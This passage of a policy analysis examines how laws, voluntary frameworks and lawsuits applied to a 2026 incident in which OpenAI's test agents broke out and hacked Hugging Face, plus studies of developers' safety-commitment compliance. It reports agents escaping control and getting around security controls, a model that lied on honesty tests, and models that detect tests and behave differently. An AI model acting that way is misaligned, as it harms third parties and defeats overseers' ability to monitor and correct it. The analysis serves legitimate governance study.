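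### Which documents applied?

Most of the main documents had some bearing on the incident, but few gave anyone the power to act on it.

| Document | Did it apply in July 2026? | What it asked for | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which also served its Seoul pledge | Yes | Safeguards during development, but only for models at the Critical level | OpenAI itself |
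| G7 code | Yes, as guidance | Testing in secure environments; sharing information about incidents | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if OpenAI had a certificate that covered this testing | Keeping to its own procedures | The auditor |
| EU AI Act | Disputed, because the models were still in testing | Reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents | The Commission, with fines only from 2 August |
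| EU Code of Practice | OpenAI had signed it, but its reach depends on the Act's | A first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office, using its powers under the Act |
| SB 53 | In force, but the state did not consider the incident reportable | Keeping to a published framework and reporting critical safety incidents | California's attorney general |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in effect | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |
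| California's general laws | Yes | Not deceiving the public or creating a public nuisance | California's attorney general |

OpenAI may not have broken its own framework, because it first confirmed on 1 September that a model had reached the Critical level. A company can therefore lose control of its agents without clearly breaking its main safety promise.

American guidance would not have helped much either. In October 2026, NIST and its partners published their practices for incidents in which agents break out of their limits, so a court could hardly treat those practices as the accepted standard in July. The practices could count for more in a case about a later incident.

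OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU, though lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful. The duty is unclear partly because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not list hacking as such. The Code of Practice does list it, but only signatories have agreed to follow the Code, and Meta, which had a breakout of its own, has not signed.

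The uncertainty has already had practical effects. OpenAI did not file a formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with the company, but a regulator that has to rely on informal contact may not learn everything it needs to know.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the incident

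SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of event, and the break-in did not clearly fit any of them. Nobody stole a model's weights. The agents did not kill or injure anyone, so the loss of control did not count. The damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test of deception, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, so a determined prosecutor might have argued that this category applied. The prosecutor would have had to prove both the deception and the greater risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold.

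SB 53's duty to follow a published framework applies even if no one is hurt. Bonta could in principle have sued over a broken commitment in the framework, but only if the commitment was precise enough to tell whether it had been broken.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes two main changes. Developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen protections throughout development to stop models from getting around internal security.

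OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is fairly narrow. It covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is helpful because conduct can meet the definition before it causes damage. But an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data might fall outside the definition, and so might one that attacked only OpenAI's own systems.

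State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought Governor Newsom should have accepted his original, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut a model down before they started training it. It would also have given them 72 hours to report an incident in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have had a better chance of meeting that test, since SB 1047 did not require deception or an injury. But OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack made a much larger disaster more likely.

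Because New York and Illinois share most of SB 53's definitions, legislators in all three states would have to fix the same gap.

### California's lawsuit

State officials acted without waiting for a new law. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama issued a subpoena for information. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco.

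In his announcement *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet upheld these allegations.

The case relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The complaint's title cites both, but not SB 53.

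OpenAI's public statements are central to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack and broke its own internal policies. He also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which it had made for nearly a decade, to support his argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

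The mention of internal policies helps California prove deception only if OpenAI told the public that it followed them. Otherwise, breaking a private rule may be careless, but it isn't deceptive. To win on deception, Bonta will have to show that specific failures contradicted specific public statements.

He also alleges that the incident was one of many. According to Xinhua's summary, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The number of incidents matters for the nuisance claim because a judge is more likely to order changes if the danger is continuing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

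California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

That penalty is far smaller than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If it instead counted a million misled users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Courts have some discretion in counting. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 a violation. A developer could therefore pay far more under an old consumer law than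 under a statute written for frontier AI.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The new safeguards could help OpenAI argue that no nuisance remains. The point about other companies is weaker, because a false statement is still false if a competitor has the same problem. Bonta's summary at his press conference was "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). That is close to the ordinary idea of negligence, although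 his suit does not rest on a negligence claim.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other non-profits had filed a broader case under the same consumer law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The non-profits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that there is a 25% chance AI's future will go very badly.

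The non-profits' case looks harder to win than Bonta's. As private plaintiffs, they will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. A company that openly describes a danger is not deceiving people about it, so the non-profits will also have to persuade the court that the conduct is unfair or unlawful despite the companies' warnings.

### The European Commission's questions

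As a regulator, the Commission can act without first filing a lawsuit. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny. In November, Uuk recounts, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

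The companies chose what to tell the public in July, but these questions are a formal request, and the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer.

The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it goes further, it could evaluate the companies' models, demand changes or impose fines.

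The companies would have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. That seems the Commission's better argument, because the duty to deal with systemic risks includes risks from a model's development. But the Commission would still have to show that this duty covered the experimental models, even though the companies had placed other models on the market. OpenAI could also object to a fine for conduct in July, before the Commission's power to fine began.

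### Will developers promise less?

Lawyers at other AI companies have probably noticed how Bonta used OpenAI's statements. A developer that had never described its test environments would have given him less evidence. He and the non-profits also cite companies' own warnings about danger against them. If these cases succeed, companies may publish fewer commitments, fewer incident reports and vaguer risk assessments, which would leave the public worse informed.

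Statutes that require a safety framework limit this effect. Under SB 53, a large developer cannot protect itself by saying nothing, because it must publish a framework covering a set list of subjects. Signatories of the EU's Code must also give the AI Office measurable risk tiers. Such rules and deception law work better together than either would alone, because deception law discourages companies from making false statements in the disclosures the rules require.

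This reply is only partly convincing, because the statutes mostly let each company decide how much to promise. OpenAI and Anthropic could also cut back their voluntary frameworks without changing the separate documents they keep for their legal duties.

But saying less would not protect a careless company from negligence and nuisance claims, which depend mainly on what it did. A weak framework might even hurt its defence if competitors had promised and done more.

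Legislators could also treat honest incident reports differently from claims about safety. American pilots can report near misses to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them, except when they involve accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI developers would let them report an escape promptly without giving prosecutors the main evidence against them. Developers would still be liable for telling customers that an escape could not happen.

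## Whether developers comply, and the case for binding rules

A court can enforce a company's promise only if the promise is definite and someone can show that the company broke it. Several research groups have tried to measure how much developers promise and how much of it they do. The companies scored fairly poorly, but the scores depend a lot on what the researchers counted. The researchers also had to rely almost entirely on what the companies disclosed.

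### How much the frameworks promise

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, made the most detailed assessment of developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we may consider" gets less credit than "we will".

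The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying its competitors, but would still miss almost half of the benchmark.

The benchmark is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. AI companies have been writing these frameworks only since 2023, while aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. But inexperience doesn't explain all the gaps. In governance, a framework combining the best practices from all twelve would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. Companies in other industries have long known how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit, yet only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and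 seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit. In risk analysis, even the combined framework would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

These scores rate published documents, so a company gets credit for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, and a careful company that publishes little will score badly. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

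### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had made the White House commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if it had published evidence, by the end of 2024, that it met the indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%.

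The companies did best on watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated sound and images, with an average score of 92%. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images and got most of these points automatically. The other half averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The sixteen companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but this doesn't fit the scores it reports for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models.

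A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. This matters most for the security of model weights, because companies have good reasons to keep their defences against theft secret. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, since a company might have tested its models without them.

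### What the 2026 evidence adds

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of compliance with the EU Code or SB 53. Oxford AIGI's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matched extracts from companies' public documents to measures in a draft of the Code, but it states that these matches do not indicate legal compliance.

The broadest assessment of 2026 is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators. The indicators include the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, but the experts decided how much weight to give each one. No company scored above C+. Mistral came last, although it has signed every chapter of the EU Code, so a signature seems a poor guide to a company's overall safety practice.

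| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: content of the framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
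| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |
| Mistral AI | Not a signatory | No framework | F |

Anthropic can score 80% in one study and 34% in the other because the studies apply different standards. The White House asked for fairly easy things, such as reporting a model's abilities, while SaferAI's criteria come from industries that have to show regulators they are safe. The studies agree more on how the companies rank than on how good any of them is, and even that agreement may partly reflect which companies publish the most.

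*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks to test whether a reader can tell when a company changes its promises. Companies published some account of the changes for eight of the revisions. For 64% of the important changes in those revisions, the company did not say both which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a general mention of the type of commitment is enough. Companies were also more likely to leave a weakened commitment out of their accounts than a strengthened one.

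About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That share falls to just under half when the 173 commitments that companies added are included. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because AI models did much of the classifying, and no other person classified the changes independently.

#### Alleged breaches

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, describes several cases collected by the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' policies. In one case, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out releasing a model if it lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

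In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that this rating required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not fully applied them. Fortune (2026) reported the claim as an alleged breach of SB 53, which had taken effect in January. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. In September the group also accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

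These are a critic's claims, and no court has ruled on them. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex still shows how hard it is to enforce a document that the accused company wrote. OpenAI could say what it had meant by its own wording, and nobody was responsible for settling the question before the release.

### The argument for binding rules

Gallagher and other critics of self-regulation use findings like these to argue for binding rules. The argument has roughly four steps:

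1. Competition pushes developers to weaken safety promises that cost them money or time.
2. Outsiders cannot check whether developers keep the promises that remain.
3. If a model causes a disaster, much of the harm will fall on people who had no say in its release.
4. The law therefore has to require what developers will not reliably do by themselves.

#### Competition

Good evidence supports the claim about competition, and some of it comes from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had admitted that a model was dangerous, it might have had to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would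 discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

Developers keep some promises despite competition. OpenAI, for example, restricted its work on Astra in August 2026 under a voluntary framework, somewhat to its own disadvantage. A company may also rewrite a promise because it has learned that the old one was badly designed, and Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell such a revision from a retreat. But four leading developers retreated from the same kind of promise, one that would have put them at the greatest disadvantage against their competitors.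 It seems unlikely that all four did so because each had separately learned that the promise was badly designed.

#### Checking

The studies support the claim that outsiders cannot check whether developers comply. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. METR's staff at Anthropic and the outside assessors at OpenAI can see much more, but only because the companies invited them.

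A law may not solve this problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes information that a developer keeps secret from problems that would remain after full disclosure. Some American courts use a commercial program to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a law could require disclosure. A frontier model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it would mislead even an inspector who had every file. Rost scored the cases alone and offers the pattern they show as a hypothesis. If it is right, legal access is necessary but far from sufficient, and governments also need to pay for better ways of testing models.

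#### Harm to others

The claim about harm to others is hard to dispute. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Lawsuits can give a developer a reason to be careful by making it pay for some of the harm it causes, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. A pandemic that began with a model's help could cost several times as much, and the people it killed could not be compensated.

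Other people also receive many of the benefits, though. If a rule delays a model that would have sped up medical research, some patients will suffer from the delay, and they had no say in it either. The argument gives a good reason not to leave the decision to developers, but it doesn't by itself show how strict a rule should be.

#### From the problem to the law

The weakest step in the case for binding rules is the last one, which requires that a law work better than the promises it replaces. The evidence for this is mixed so far. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, by Zhu's count.

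But Gallagher complains that the separate document Anthropic keeps for SB 53 is much less substantial than its voluntary policy, because it sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Zhu also found no sign that companies became more open about their revisions once SB 53 took effect. They failed to identify 60% of changes before and 67% after, although eight revisions are too few to show a trend.

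Supporters of binding rules can reasonably reply that these laws are too weak to be a fair test, but their case then rests on stronger laws that nobody has yet tried on frontier models. The closest comparison may be the regulation of medical devices. Rost rates the accountability of the US Food and Drug Administration as strong, because the agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can order recalls afterwards. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, but most of them do one narrow task that its reviewers can assess, and none used generative AI.

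### The arguments against

#### Legislators may fix immature practice in place

Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, so a detailed law could require companies to keep using methods that no longer work. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to a California Assembly analysis, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep up with the technology. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. He considers it arguably a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive. Even Gallagher concedes that Ball is probably right about who should write the technical standards.

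Anthropic's experience with biology tests supports the concern that binding rules could lock in outdated tests. A law written in 2023 might well have required the quick tests that no longer settle whether Anthropic's models are dangerous. Roberts and Ziosi raise a similar objection to formal technical standards for frontier AI.

The objection is much weaker for governance. SaferAI's results suggest that companies already know how to govern risk and mostly choose not to. A law could require an independent risk officer, an internal audit and a named person who can stop a release, none of which would become obsolete with the next model. Legislators could leave the test methods to a body that can change them quickly.

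#### Rules may differ between countries

According to CSIS, the US government wants a single federal framework to replace differing state laws and reduce the burden on American companies. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

The burden of complying with several sets of rules looks modest so far, since a developer can follow the strictest state law everywhere and the European rules as well. It would become serious if one country required something that another forbade, such as giving a foreign government a model without its safeguards.

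Different rules are also useful while nobody knows which work best. CSIS calls the American states "laboratories of democracy", and a federal law passed now could end Illinois's experiment with yearly audits before it produces results.

#### Compliance work may displace safety work

Few people can design a good test for biological weapons risk, and writing reports for regulators takes time they could spend testing. xAI has made a broader complaint that parts of the EU Code harm innovation. Nobody seems to have measured how much safety work such rules displace. Developers could help by publishing how their safety staff divide their time.

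Binding rules could also have the opposite effect. A safety team that wants two more weeks of tests has a stronger case if the law requires them, because the managers who want to release the model can't simply overrule the team.

Karnofsky's remark about pressure suggests a more serious version of the worry, which is that the people who assess a model have a stronger reason to find it safe if admitting that it is dangerous brings a burdensome legal duty. Heavier penalties would make this worse as long as the company does its own assessment, and would work better if someone outside the company did it.

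### Required transparency with outside checks

Many people in this debate want the law to require disclosure and outsiders to check it, which is a middle course between voluntary promises and detailed regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53 built on, calls this approach "trust but verify."

SB 53 relies mostly on trusting developers rather than verifying their claims. The California report warned that transparency alone is insufficient, citing tobacco companies that misled the public even though the evidence was available. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes this warning and argues that, without a strong requirement for third-party verification, California may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise calls for rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies'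 safety and security practices. Ziosi and colleagues view SB 53 more favorably, calling it a critical first step, but say it should not be the last.

Gallagher doubts that audits alone would achieve much, because a company that writes an easy framework will pass. She points to financial accounting, where a specialist non-profit writes the rules for American companies and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system for AI, in which the government sets the results it wants and licensed private bodies compete to find ways of achieving them. Competition could encourage new methods, but it could also encourage leniency if developers choose the least demanding body, so the government would need enough expertise to notice this.

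Zhu proposes a less demanding requirement that whenever a developer revises its framework, it list each important change and say whether the commitment has become stronger or weaker. Developers could still change their practices, and the disclosure would take little staff time. The EU's AI Office already receives every update from the Code's signatories, so it could start comparing versions without a new law.

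#### What would show that it works

Incident reports are probably the best evidence of whether outside checks work. OpenAI learned about the July attack from the victim, and California alleges that the company did not publicly disclose most of the cases in which it lost control of agents. If outside checks work, auditors who search a company's records should find few serious incidents that it has not already reported to the regulator.

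The first Illinois audits, due after the requirement begins in 2028, will be harder to interpret. A clean report could mean that the company followed its framework, that the auditor missed something or that the framework required very little. A state could test the auditors by having a second team repeat some of the work without seeing the first team's conclusions. Researchers could also rescore the frameworks each year against SaferAI's criteria. If audit results improved while those scores fell, companies would probably be passing audits because their frameworks committed them to less.

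Even stronger evidence would be an outside finding that led a developer to delay a release or add a safeguard, with enough detail published by the developer or regulator for others to judge whether the change was needed. Comparing states will not help much, because the same few companies operate in all of them. A few years without a catastrophe would not prove much either, since a rare disaster may not happen for a long time even under bad rules.
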